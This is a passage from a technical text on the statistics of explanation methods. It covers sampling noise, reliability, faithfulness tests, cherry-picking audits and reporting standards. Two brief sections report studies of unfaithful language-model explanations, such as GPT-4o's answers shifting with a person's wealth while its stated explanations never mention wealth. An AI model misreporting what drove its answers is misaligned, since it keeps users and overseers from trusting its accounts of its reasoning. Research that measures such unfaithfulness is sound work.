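| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Matton and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 gave more faithful explanations than the two more advanced models on the social-bias questions. The intervals are too wide to firmly support this conclusion. If the estimates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were independent and roughly normal, the probability that GPT-3.5's explanations are more faithful than GPT-4o's would be about 77%.

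Intervals for single questions are even wider. One question asked which of two men at a bake sale was incompetent, and described one man as rich and the other as having a low income. GPT-4o's faithfulness on this question, a correlation across only three concepts, was −0.34, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.28. The effects are more informative than the correlation here. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, yet its explanations never mentioned wealth. The smallest effects for the question were 0.03, which could be due to sampling alone. With three common answers and 50 responses per version, a plain estimate would average about 0.04 even if a concept had no effect.

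The 50 responses also all answer a single wording of each altered question. With the variances from the invented maths case, one wording and 50 answers give a standard error of 0.21 for the average over all wordings, but counting only the variation between answers gives 0.06. Sharing information between questions may capture some of the variation between wordings, but measuring it directly requires several rewrites that make the same change. The intervals also don't account for mistakes by GPT-4o, whose rewrites Matton and colleagues found generally good but sometimes wrong.

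### Removing the randomness from the reference

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead build a benchmark whose reference effects contain no sampling noise. They write a causal model for each of three tasks: screening CVs, detecting diseases from forum posts and predicting violence against nurses. A model specifies, for example, how gender affects education and how education affects work experience. A program draws a value for every concept, and GPT-4o turns the values into a text of about 300 to 350 words.

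To create a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, updates the concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so the same instructions should always produce the same text. The reference effect is then a single difference, f(x′) − f(x), and needs no averaging. Toker and colleagues point out that at a higher temperature, the two texts would also differ through random word choices unrelated to the concept.

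At temperature zero, GPT-4o can write only one text for each combination of values, and the texts become generic and repetitive. Toker and colleagues therefore also give it a persona, with details such as the writer's job and hobbies, and a template taken from real texts. They keep both the same in the original and the counterfactual, which restores variety between examples without adding noise within a pair.

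The effect is exact only for the chosen persona, template and version of GPT-4o. An average over many personas and templates is an estimate and needs a standard error. Even at temperature zero, changing one concept can alter an early word and, through it, much of the text that follows, so the reference effect can include changes in style. If the explained model samples its answers, the variation from that sampling also remains.

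The choice of reference affected which explanation method looked best. Rewriting by a language model beat matching on the restaurant reviews, where the reference was a human edit. But on the new benchmark, rewriting had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method. That matching method also correctly showed which of two changes had the larger effect on each predicted class in 74% of comparisons, while rewriting did so in 49%, about the same as guessing. Toker and colleagues suggest that rewriting did well on the restaurant reviews because language models are good at imitating human edits, while matching did well on the new benchmark because it draws on texts produced by the same causal process as the reference.

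## Comparing attribution methods fairly

Two attribution methods will usually rank the words of the same review differently. The methods may estimate different quantities, in which case no number of draws will make the rankings agree. Or they may estimate almost the same quantity, with sampling noise changing the order of the words in each ranking. One run of each method does not show which explanation is correct, but a second run of each often does.

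### How noise lowers agreement

The reliability of a method is the correlation between the scores from two independent runs, calculated across features. Each score is a target plus an error. The errors of independent runs have nothing in common, so the runs share only the targets, and

reliability = variance of targets / (variance of targets + variance of errors).

The ten invented words from the discussion of rankings have targets spaced evenly from 0 to 0.27, and each word's effect has a standard deviation of 0.20 across draws. The variance of the targets is 0.0074. With eight draws per word, the error variance is 0.04/8 = 0.005, so the reliability is 0.60.

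Noise also lowers the correlation between two different methods, an effect known as attenuation. If the methods' errors are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

If the targets of two methods correlate at 0.9 and the methods have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.62. Someone who sees only the observed correlation may conclude that the methods measure quite different things.

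The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability rises when a method uses k times as many draws:

new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability).

Taking four times as many draws raises a reliability of 0.6 to 2.4/2.8, or about 0.86. The ten words give the same value with 32 draws each. The same increase raises the other method's reliability from 0.8 to 0.94, and the observed correlation between the two methods rises from 0.62 to 0.81, although neither method's target has changed.

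The analyst can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the attenuation formula. The estimate is rough when it is based on only a few features, and it can exceed 1. The two runs used to estimate each reliability need fresh draws, since reusing a stored set of counterfactual inputs would make the method look too reliable. The correction also fails if the two methods share draws, because the same random replacements can push both sets of scores in the same direction.

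### The disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues named the conflict between explanation methods the "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom had encountered the problem in their daily work, and built a framework for measuring how often explanations disagree. They left the reasons for the disagreement to later research.

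Sampling noise is one possible reason that attribution methods disagree, because popular methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP rely on random perturbations. If two methods have an observed correlation of 0.62 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, correcting for noise raises the correlation to 0.89, so most of the disagreement is noise. If the reliabilities are 0.95 and 1, the corrected correlation is only 0.64, and the methods estimate different quantities. Counting disagreements between single runs does not distinguish these cases.

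Some published disagreements are clearly too large for sampling noise to explain. For example, Harbecke and Alt's resampling scores have a correlation of 0.52 with scores from deleting the word. Deletion involves no sampling, so its scores have a reliability of 1. With 100 draws, the number Harbecke and Alt used, the scores for the ten invented words would have a reliability of 0.95. If the real resampling scores were about as reliable, correcting for noise would raise the correlation only to 0.53.

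*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model being explained so that explanation methods agree more closely on it. This may help a developer who can change the model, but not someone who has to explain an existing one. If the disagreement comes from noise, taking more draws is simpler. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since two methods can be wrong in the same way.

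### Faithfulness tests reward larger budgets

Researchers often compare attribution methods with a faithfulness test, which replaces the features a method ranks highest and measures how far the explained model's output falls. Pixel flipping, described in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), replaces an image's pixels one by one, from most to least relevant, and records the output after each step. A smaller area under the resulting curve indicates a better ranking.

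Hase and colleagues use two related measures for text:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with the top-ranked words replaced)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with all other words replaced).

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were each averaged over four sizes of the top-ranked set, from 5% to 50% of the words. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Noise in the scores lowers a method's result, because a noisy ranking sometimes puts the wrong feature first. Suppose the two most important words in every review have effects of 0.27 and 0.20, like "superb" and "acting", and the test replaces only the top-ranked word. If a method without sampling ranks the right word first in 85% of the reviews, its mean drop is 0.260. A sampling method estimates the right effects, but its mean drop depends on the number of draws.

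| Draws per word | Reviews with the right word first | Mean drop in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 0.256 |
| 111 | 97.5% | 0.268 |
| 225 | 99.7% | 0.270 |

The sampling method performs worse than the other method with 20 draws but better with 111, so a comparison at a single budget ranks two implementations with particular settings, not the methods in general. It is better to give every method the same amount of computation and repeat the test at several budgets, so that readers can see where the ranking changes and where more computation brings little improvement.

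Hase and colleagues limited each method to 1,000 passes through the explained model, counting both forward passes, which compute an output, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. LIME used 996 passes for the explanation and four for the test, according to the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods*. Hase and colleagues also reran their search methods with 250 passes per set size. Random search tries random sets of words and keeps the one with the best test result. Parallel local search runs ten searches at once and improves each set by swapping one word at a time. The table shows comprehensiveness in percentage points for ordinarily trained models.

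| Dataset | Random, 250 passes | Local, 250 passes | Random, 1,000 passes | Local, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 49.5 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| FEVER | 29.1 | 25.8 | 32.5 | 37.7 |
| MultiRC | 32.3 | 28.4 | 35.3 | 40.0 |

On FEVER and MultiRC, local search did worse than random search at the smaller budget and better at the larger one. Most of the leads at 250 passes could be due to chance. In the 24 comparisons at that budget, random search was significantly better in one and local search in seven.

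Even "equal compute" needs a definition. One LIME run ranks all the words, so the same ranking works for all four set sizes, whereas a search must start again for each size. With 1,000 passes in total, search gets 250 per size, while LIME can use all 1,000 for its ranking. The same number of passes can also take different amounts of time. On the dataset with the longest texts, explaining 500 inputs took 2.5 hours with LIME and 11 hours with integrated gradients. If a method uses a generator, the budget should also include calls to the generator.

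The search methods also had the advantage of optimizing the measure used in the test. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. This shows that LIME's top-ranked words were far from the best set under that measure, but LIME was not designed to find such a set.

### Replacements inside the test

A faithfulness test also has to replace features, so it requires the same choice between fixed markers and a generator. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) ran pixel flipping once with zeros and once with random noise as replacements. It argues that the output drops both because information is lost and because the altered image looks unnatural, and that the test result doesn't separate these two effects.

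Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text: hiding them from the model's attention mechanism, replacing them with a mask token, deleting them, setting their internal encoding to zero, and averaging the prediction over substitutes sampled from a language model. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers with different seeds on each of two datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and measured accuracy. They reasoned that accuracy would fall further if the altered text was less familiar to the classifier. Accuracy was highest with attention hiding and mask tokens. With language model sampling, it was regularly more than ten points lower than with the best option.

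This result may count less against using a generator than it seems to, because the comparison was uneven. The classifier's answer was the majority vote over ten random selections of words to remove for the other four options, but it came from a single selection for the language model, which took over ten times as long. A majority vote tends to be more accurate than one answer, so part of the gap may come from the voting. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of familiarity. If a language model replaces "superb" with "wooden" and the classifier changes its answer, measured accuracy can fall even though the classifier has correctly classified a natural review.

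Hase and colleagues address this problem by training the classifier on texts with words removed. This made accuracy up to 22.9 points more robust and nearly eliminated the differences between the replacement options they tested with it. It also lowered random search's comprehensiveness by up to 24 points. Test results therefore depend partly on how the explained model reacts to altered text, so results from differently trained models are not comparable.

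#### Refilling the top-ranked words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, let a second language model, the editor, write the test's replacements. The explained model was Gemma-2b, in one version trained for the classification task and one general-purpose version that follows instructions. The test works as follows:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest.
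2. Tell the editor which other label to aim for, and let it fill the gaps.
3. If the explained model's label does not change, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The method that needs the least masking counts as the most faithful. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested six methods with three editors on 200 examples from each of three datasets. The table shows the mean percentage of masked tokens for the task-trained model on film-review sentences.

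| Ranking | Editor: Pythia-1.4B | Editor: Pythia-2.8B | Editor: GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Zeroing one token at a time | 35.5 | 36.6 | 33.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 45.9 | 44.9 |
| Random order | 44.6 | 46.0 | 44.3 |

The means have no confidence intervals, but we can bound the standard error of their differences. Every result lies between 10 and 50, so two methods differ by at most 40 points on any example, and the standard error of their mean difference over 200 examples is at most 40/√200, or 2.8 points. The gap of more than ten points between the gradient and KernelSHAP is too large to be due to chance. The gap of one to two points between the gradient and zeroing tokens may well be due to chance. It appears with all three editors, but this is weak confirmation because they rewrote the same examples.

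KernelSHAP did no better than a random order. Its scores may contain little information about this model, or it may have used too few perturbations. The main text does not give the number used. For a text of 200 tokens, an ordinary linear regression needs at least 200 perturbations to determine a score for every token, and many more to make the scores precise. The gradient methods have no sampling noise, so using too few perturbations would put only KernelSHAP at a disadvantage. Running KernelSHAP twice with different seeds would help distinguish the two explanations, since a reliability near zero would suggest that it used too few perturbations.

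The editors kept the text natural. A sentence counted as unusual if a model gave it a lower probability than 99% of original sentences. For the general-purpose model, between 1% and 11% of the edited film-review sentences were unusual, compared with 97% or more when the gaps were filled with a marker for unknown words. With that model, the three editors also produced similar rankings of the attribution methods, while the rankings from cruder replacements did not match the editors' rankings or each other well. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as a reason to trust the editors. But all three editors were trained on the same task in the same way, so they may share a bias.

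Because the editor knows which label to aim for, the test measures how little text someone must rewrite to change the label on purpose. A method that estimates the mean effect of typical replacements may rank words differently without being wrong. If the editor samples its text, the result also varies by chance. For example, if a fill changed the label with probability 0.2 at every level, regardless of which tokens were masked, the result would average 34% with a standard deviation of 16 points, so it would be worth sampling several fills per level.

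### When method and test share a generator

If a method and a test use the same generator, the test shares any bias the generator introduces into the scores, so it cannot expose that bias. Suppose language model A gives "superb" a mean effect of 0.27 and "acting" 0.20, while language model B gives them 0.15 and 0.22. The same method then ranks "superb" first with A and "acting" first with B. The table shows the drop when the test replaces each method's top word.

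| Generator used for the scores | Test with A | Test with B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Each version scores higher than the other when the test uses its own generator. Testing only with A would therefore show a clear lead for the version that uses A. Crossing the generators, which means testing every method with every generator, shows that the two versions are equally good on average. It also measures the advantage of a matching generator, which is 0.07 here, since the mean score is 0.245 when the generators match and 0.175 when they don't. If crossing is impractical, the analyst can test with a third generator that no method uses, preferably one with different training data.

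The attribution method and the test that evaluates it must also use separate draws to avoid the winner's curse, even when they share a generator on purpose. With 20 draws for each word, choosing the word with the larger average and testing it on the same draws gives a mean drop of about 0.28, which is more than the 0.27 a perfect ranking would achieve. Testing on new draws gives the correct figure of 0.256.

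Published results sometimes suggest, without establishing, that a method has an advantage in tests that resemble it. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) compares RISE, an image method, with a modified version, RISE+. On one classifier, RISE+ improved on RISE by 14% in the ordinary deletion test and by 25% in a modified test, Deletion+. But the percentages exaggerate the contrast because RISE's scores were lower in Deletion+. The absolute improvements were 0.057 and 0.064. On a second classifier, they were 0.026 and 0.041. That difference is somewhat larger, but it could also mean that Deletion+ is more sensitive.

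### An inpainter in three image methods

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen changed only what three attribution methods use to fill the removed region. Originally, the sliding patch method covers one square of the image at a time with grey, LIME greys out random groups of regions, and MP2 blurs a growing area until the classifier no longer recognizes the object. In the new versions, an image generator called an inpainter fills the region instead.

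The comparison used 2,000 photographs of objects and 2,000 of places. The table shows the localization error and deletion score for the object photographs. The localization error is the share of images in which a box derived from the attribution scores misses the object. The deletion score is the area under the pixel-flipping curve. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Localization error, original | With inpainter | Deletion score, original | With inpainter |
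|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 39.0% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.1% | 26.6% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The inpainter helped every time, but some of the gains are small. The improved sliding patch has a localization error of about 39%, which is about the same as drawing a box around the whole image. The localization test also assumes that the classifier relies on the object, not its surroundings.

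The deletion test sets pixels to zero and involves no inpainting, so a shared generator cannot explain the better deletion scores. If anything, the zeroed pixels resemble the grey patches that the original methods use, yet those methods still did worse.

Agarwal and Nguyen also checked how much LIME's scores change with the random seed. For each of 1,000 images, they ran the grey and inpainted versions five times each, with 500 perturbed images per run, and compared all ten pairs of runs for each version. The inpainted version gave more similar scores on three measures of similarity. They attribute this to the classifier often giving the true class a near-zero probability when regions are grey, whichever regions are missing. The classifier gave about 20% of the grey images one of just three labels, including "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze". In terms of the reliability formula, the scores then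 differ little between regions, so even moderate noise can reorder them.

These experiments don't separate the effect of realistic replacements from the effect of random sampling. The inpainter returns one filled image for each image and mask, so the methods never average over several draws for the same gap. LIME's scores varied because the choice of masked regions varied. The result suggests that realistic replacements can make scores more repeatable, but an inpainter that samples would add variation that the study did not include. To separate the two effects, one could compare grey patches, one stored inpainting per mask, and a fresh inpainting for every draw, using the same number of classifier calls for each. The study's other robustness checks varied the size of the patch or mask, which also changes the quantity being estimated.

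### Counting inputs, not runs

Two methods should be compared by the difference between their results on the same input, because inputs differ greatly in how easily the output falls. Suppose each method's results have a standard deviation of 0.25 across inputs and the two methods' results correlate at 0.92. By the formula for the variance of a difference, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. With 30 inputs, the standard error of the mean difference is then 0.018, compared with 0.065 if each method is tested on its own 30 inputs.

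The benefit of pairing depends on this correlation, which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) calls inter-method reliability when calculated from ranks. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) found a value of 0.82 for a feature-replacement test on wine data, at which pairing would remove roughly four-fifths of the variance. For most of their other measures, the value was below 0.5. A low value does not always mean the test is flawed, because methods with different targets may do well on different inputs.

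If the test samples its replacements, it should use the same draws for both methods wherever they select the same words. Two methods that both rank "superb" first then get exactly the same result. With 20 separate draws each, their results would typically differ by 0.10 by chance alone. Where the methods select different words, each needs its own draws, and the number of draws should be the same for both.

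Repeated runs are nested within inputs, so the nested formula, between/K + within/(KR), gives the variance of the mean difference for K inputs with R runs each. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 between inputs and 0.05 between runs on the same input. With 30 inputs and ten runs each, the standard error is 0.018. An analyst who treats the 300 results as independent gets 0.0065. If the mean difference is 0.02, the analyst's 95% interval runs from 0.007 to 0.033, which suggests that one method is better. The correct interval runs from −0.018 to 0.058, which includes zero. A standard error of 0.0065 would be correct for 300 inputs with one run each, so when more inputs are available, running each once is a much better use of the same computation.

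The general rule is that treating m results per input as independent understates the variance by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between results on the same input. Here ρ is 0.01/0.0125 = 0.8 and the factor is 8.2, so the interval should be nearly three times as wide.

Treating pairs of runs as independent samples exaggerates the sample size even more than treating individual runs that way. Five runs form 10 pairs and 20 runs form 190, so four times as many runs give 19 times as many pairs. In the LIME experiment, 1,000 images gave 10,000 pairs for each version, but the sample size for a claim about images is still 1,000. The analyst should first average the results from the pairs within each image, then calculate the interval from those averages.

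The bootstrap works for results that aren't plain averages if the analyst resamples inputs and keeps each input's test results together across all methods and runs. Hase and colleagues resampled both inputs and model seeds 100,000 times because their claims concern classifiers trained in a certain way, not one particular classifier. Their ten seeds per dataset give only a rough idea of how much models vary.

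The resampling unit matters when a test set contains several answers to the same question. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether language models disclose that outside information, such as a user's suggestion, changed their answer. In two of their test sets, each question appears with several kinds of information, so answers to the same question are related. They resampled questions to keep these answers together.

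Even a correctly computed interval can leave out some errors. Zhou and colleagues sampled four answers without the suggestion and labelled the suggestion influential if at most one matched it, and non-influential if at least three did. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer 40% of the time without the suggestion, and has given it with the suggestion present. This procedure would label the suggestion influential with probability 0.48 and non-influential with probability 0.18, and would leave the case unscored (two matches) with probability 0.35. Resampling questions accounts for the resulting scatter, but if the labels are wrong more often in one direction, the whole interval shifts.

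For a claim about a single review, the analyst resamples complete runs instead of inputs.

### Why repeatability is not enough

Some comparisons reward methods for giving the same scores in every run. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups, and consistency is one of the seven qualities that they use to classify them. Schiller and colleagues define repeatability as the average similarity between one explanation u and M others computed with different seeds:

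repeatability = (1/M) × Σ similarity(u, uₘ).

A perfectly repeatable attribution method can still be inaccurate. Ranking words alphabetically gets a perfect score for repeatability, and so does always replacing "superb" with "wonderful", which gives an attribution of 0.02, 0.25 away from the target. The average of two random draws is very noisy but slightly more accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 0.22. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) separates reliability, the consistency of a measurement, from validity, whether it measures what it should. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. For example, K-Means backgrounds for SHAP gave stable but inaccurate rankings.

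The choice of similarity measure can also hide instability. Schiller and colleagues studied scores that measure each feature's contribution to a model's uncertainty by the variance of the feature's attribution across several predictions from the same model. On wine data with 11 features, the two sampling methods looked highly repeatable by cosine similarity but almost random by rank correlation.

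| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| SHAP | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.95 | 0.13 |

These figures are for one of the two ways of generating the predictions, and the other gave a similar pattern. The scores are variances, which are never negative, so vectors of scores point in roughly the same direction whatever the order of the scores. If 11 scores all have the same average and vary independently by 20% of it from run to run, two runs have a cosine similarity of about 0.96 even though their rankings are unrelated.

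SHAP seems to have given every feature nearly the same score here. Schiller and colleagues report the entropy of the scores, which is largest when all the scores are equal. It was 2.38 for SHAP, and the maximum for 11 features is 2.40. SHAP also had the best result on their measure of stability under small changes to the input, as one would expect from scores that hardly distinguish between features.

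Repeatability is therefore most useful alongside a measure of accuracy, such as the distance from the same method's scores at a very large budget. If repeatability is low but the average error at that large budget is small, more draws are needed. High repeatability suggests a bias that more draws will not remove if the scores are far from a reference for the intended target.

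## Writing up the result

A published score of 0.27 looks the same whether it comes from ten draws or 10,000, and whichever generator supplied the replacements. Readers can judge it only if the analyst also reports how it came about. A minimum report has ten items:

- The target quantity, in words or as a formula. The score for "superb" is 0.27 when the language model chooses the replacement, but 0.39 when all three replacements are equally likely.
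- The generator, with its version and sampling settings. Changing the temperature alone changes the target.
- The number of draws at each stage. If the explained model samples its answers, one answer to each of 100 counterfactual inputs gives a more precise score than ten answers to each of ten.
- The unit of repetition, meaning what was new each time: a draw, a complete run, an input or a trained model. This determines which sources of variation the error bar covers.
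- The mean. The target is an expectation, and other summaries can be far from it. The median effect for "superb" is 0.02.
- The standard deviation across draws. Other analysts can use it to plan their own number of draws.
- The standard error or an interval, and how the analyst calculated it. Readers can then judge the score's precision without working it out themselves.
- Rejected draws, with the rule for rejecting them. Discarding "wooden" as unnatural would lower the score to 0.08.
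- The seed for each stage. A colleague can then repeat the run and look for mistakes, provided that the seeds control every random step.
- The stored counterfactual inputs, with the explained model's output for each. If a company withdraws its language model, the seeds become useless, but anyone can still recalculate the score from the stored file.

Some of this is already standard in machine learning. The NeurIPS conference has a checklist, reproduced in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), under which authors should state which sources of variation their error bars include, how they calculated the bars, what they assumed and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. An author could follow these guidelines and still leave out the target quantity and the generator.

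Such omissions can matter more than sampling noise. When Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in an instruction-tuned Llama model, they varied how the program combined scores across sentences and what it put in place of the original signal. One combination of these settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086.

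### A complete report and two poor ones

Suppose the analyst in the running example makes 100 draws, and the three replacements come up exactly as often as their probabilities suggest. A complete report could read as follows:

> Replacing "superb" in "The acting is superb" lowers the classifier's probability of a positive rating by 0.27 on average, from 0.92 to 0.65 (standard error 0.032, 95% normal interval 0.21 to 0.33). The average is over the words that masked language model M (version 1.2, temperature 1, full vocabulary) proposes for the gap, given the rest of the sentence, and is estimated from 100 independent draws with one classifier output each. The interval covers only variation between draws, not the effects of retraining the classifier, changing the language model or scoring other reviews. The effects have a standard deviation of 0.32 across draws. "Wonderful" came up 60 times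 (effect 0.02), "passable" ten times (0.42) and "wooden" 30 times (0.72). The analyst chose seed 7 in advance, rejected no draws and made no other runs. The accompanying file contains all 100 altered reviews and their outputs.

A poor report might give only the attribution for "superb", 0.27, without its uncertainty. An analyst who drew ten replacements for "superb" and got "wonderful" six times, "passable" once and "wooden" three times would report the same number, even though its 95% t interval would run from 0.03 to 0.51.

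Another poor version is "superb: 0.27 ± 0.03". Readers could take the 0.03 for a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% margin. A standard error of 0.03 gives the 95% interval in the full report, but a 95% margin of 0.03 gives an interval of only 0.24 to 0.30, which would take about 430 draws.

Writing "0.27 ± 0.32", with the standard deviation after the ±, gives a range of −0.05 to 0.59. This suggests that some replacements raise the classifier's output, although none does. The NeurIPS checklist warns against symmetric error bars that include impossible values when a distribution is lopsided.

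The full report avoids this by listing the three effects. The mean and standard deviation are not enough, because very different sets of effects can share both. If a word had two equally likely replacements, one raising the output by 0.05 and the other lowering it by 0.59, the mean would still be 0.27 and the standard deviation 0.32, but half the replacements would reverse the label, compared with 30% for "superb". Listing the replacement words also lets readers judge whether they are realistic. With a full vocabulary, the analyst can list the most frequent replacements and show the remaining effects in a histogram.

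### Choosing among runs

The statement "made no other runs" belongs in the report because the stated error does not apply to a run chosen for its result. With ten draws per run, the standard error is 0.100. The highest of 20 normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above their mean, so an analyst who makes 20 runs and reports the highest score would report about 0.46 instead of 0.27.

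Reporting an interval around the selected score does little to correct for the selection. A valid 95% interval lies entirely above the target in about 2.5% of runs, but the interval for the highest of 20 runs does so about 40% of the time. Averaging all 20 scores would have required no further runs and given a standard error of 0.022.

Larger runs leave less room for picking a favorable result. With 100 draws each, the best of 20 runs would give about 0.33. But someone who wants a particular ranking may need only a few runs. With 20 draws per word, "acting" outranks "superb" in one run in five, so five runs give a 67% chance that it does so at least once.

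An analyst may select results unintentionally by rerunning the program whenever a result looks odd and stopping when it looks sensible. This favours scores that match expectations.

### What an audit can detect

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals et al., 2026) studies selective reporting for a related kind of explanation, which describes a small change that would reverse a decision. In its fictional example, a lender tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. The lender's search also found that changing only her gender to male would have been enough. The lender withholds this explanation, even though it claims to prefer those that change the fewest features.

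Hinns and colleagues rank all the explanations that the chosen models and methods can produce for an input x, using a stated measure of quality. An explanation e is cherry-picked if

rankₓ(e) > 1,

that is, if a better one was available. This definition does not carry over directly to attribution scores, because no single run is the best one. For scores, the equivalent fault is choosing a run after seeing its result.

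A provider can also choose the quality measure afterwards. In another invented loan case, the explanation with the fewest changes alters the applicant's gender. If the provider instead claims to minimize the distance between the original and altered inputs, an explanation that leaves gender unchanged ranks first. Both measures are common, so an auditor has no obvious reason to object.

#### Three levels of access

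At the first level, the auditor has the full code, the seeds and the stated quality measure. Hinns and colleagues tested this with census income data and DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactual explanations, using ten seeds per input. The provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to report the closest explanation, the auditor could show this was false. When the provider claimed to report the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancy in the first ten inputs, but found discrepancies in eight of the first 100. An auditor who checked ten of those 100 inputs at random would have a 42% chance of missing all eight.

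At the second level, some details, such as the seeds, are missing, so the auditor might check whether the reported explanations are worse than they should be. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, one restricted to non-sensitive features and one unrestricted, averaging over 500 inputs. In 25 pairs, the restricted run looked better because it changed fewer features on average. The version of DiCE they used stops at the first valid explanation it finds, so its results depend heavily on chance. A more thorough search might make selection easier to detect.

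At the third level, the auditor sees only the explanations. Hinns and colleagues consider detection infeasible in almost all realistic cases, because some combination of model and method could have produced nearly any explanation. One exception is when the explanations are too complex for the type of model the provider claims to use. For instance, a linear model cannot approve high incomes for one gender and low incomes for the other.

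Even with full access, repeating a run with its declared seed shows only that the procedure can produce the reported result, not how many other runs the provider made and left out. Hinns and colleagues therefore put more weight on rules fixed in advance than on detecting omitted runs afterwards. They propose that providers declare their seeds beforehand or follow a protocol that aggregates over several seeds. Providers should also disclose all settings and state the computing budget as a number of evaluations or iterations, since the same time limit allows more work on faster hardware. Developers should make every seed controllable, auditors should test how much results change with other seeds, and regulators should agree on standard procedures for each field, such as banking.

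#### Checking attribution scores with fresh draws

An auditor who can run the model and the generator can also check a reported attribution score against a new estimate from many more draws, because both estimate the same fixed number. Suppose a provider reports 0.46 from ten draws, and the auditor reproduces it with the declared seed. The auditor then makes 1,000 fresh draws and gets 0.27. The reported score is about 1.9 standard errors above the auditor's estimate. By chance, roughly 3% of honest runs would give a score at least this far above it.

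One such case proves little, but a pattern is easier to see over many reviews. Over 30 reviews, the differences should average about zero if the provider reports honestly, but 0.56 standard errors if it always reports the higher of just two runs. Thirty reviews would usually be enough to notice that bias.

Fresh draws do not correct the bias that arises when a provider chooses the target quantity after seeing the scores. A provider who wants a high score can switch to equally likely replacements and report 0.39, and every rerun will confirm it. To prevent this, the provider has to choose the target and generator before computing any scores.

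### Seeds that neither side can choose

How far a declared seed can be trusted depends on when the provider declared it, since a provider can try 20 seeds privately and then declare the most convenient one. An individual applicant is unlikely to notice. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that consistency checks require many predictions with their explanations, and an applicant usually has one of each.

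Their alternative is a protocol for LIME explanations of confidential models. The provider commits to a secret random number, the customer sends another, and the sum of the two determines the perturbations, so neither side can control them. The provider also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer check the computation without seeing the model's weights. For neural networks on three standard datasets, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. These perturbations came from simple distributions, and a proof that also covered a large language model generating them would probably take far longer.

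*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) addresses a similar problem in audits of private datasets. The data holder first registers a cryptographic fingerprint of every item with several independent servers. A public network emits a new random number every three seconds, and the number that appears two rounds later determines which items the holder must reveal.

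Secretly repeating the sampling can distort an audit. Suppose ten of 1,000 items are flawed and the audit samples 100. The sample misses all ten flawed items with probability 0.35. If the holder can secretly draw five samples and show only the best, that probability rises to 0.88. To prevent this, the holder must register under a name agreed in advance, and the servers accept only one registration per name. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest.

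An analyst could obtain a seed in much the same way, by publishing a fingerprint of the model, the generator settings and the input, and then using a later public random number as the seed. This is excessive for routine work, where fixing seeds 1 to 20 in a dated plan and averaging all 20 runs is enough if nobody has a strong motive to cheat.

### Displaying many features

For a review or a table with a few dozen features, the clearest plot is usually a dot for each score with a line for its interval. The caption should say what the line covers, for example "95% interval for new draws from the same language model", because the word "uncertainty" alone is ambiguous. In a user study reported in *FINCH* (2025), the meaning of the uncertainty display at first confused the participants, who were all highly experienced in machine learning. One took it for the uncertainty of the model's prediction,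 but they all came to understand it.

Rankings need their own display, because readers cannot see from separate intervals how often two features trade places. Hwang and colleagues, who want analysts to report the distribution of explanations, give an example for the rejected loan applicant. It summarizes five SHAP runs with the same model:

| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
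|---|---|---|---|---|
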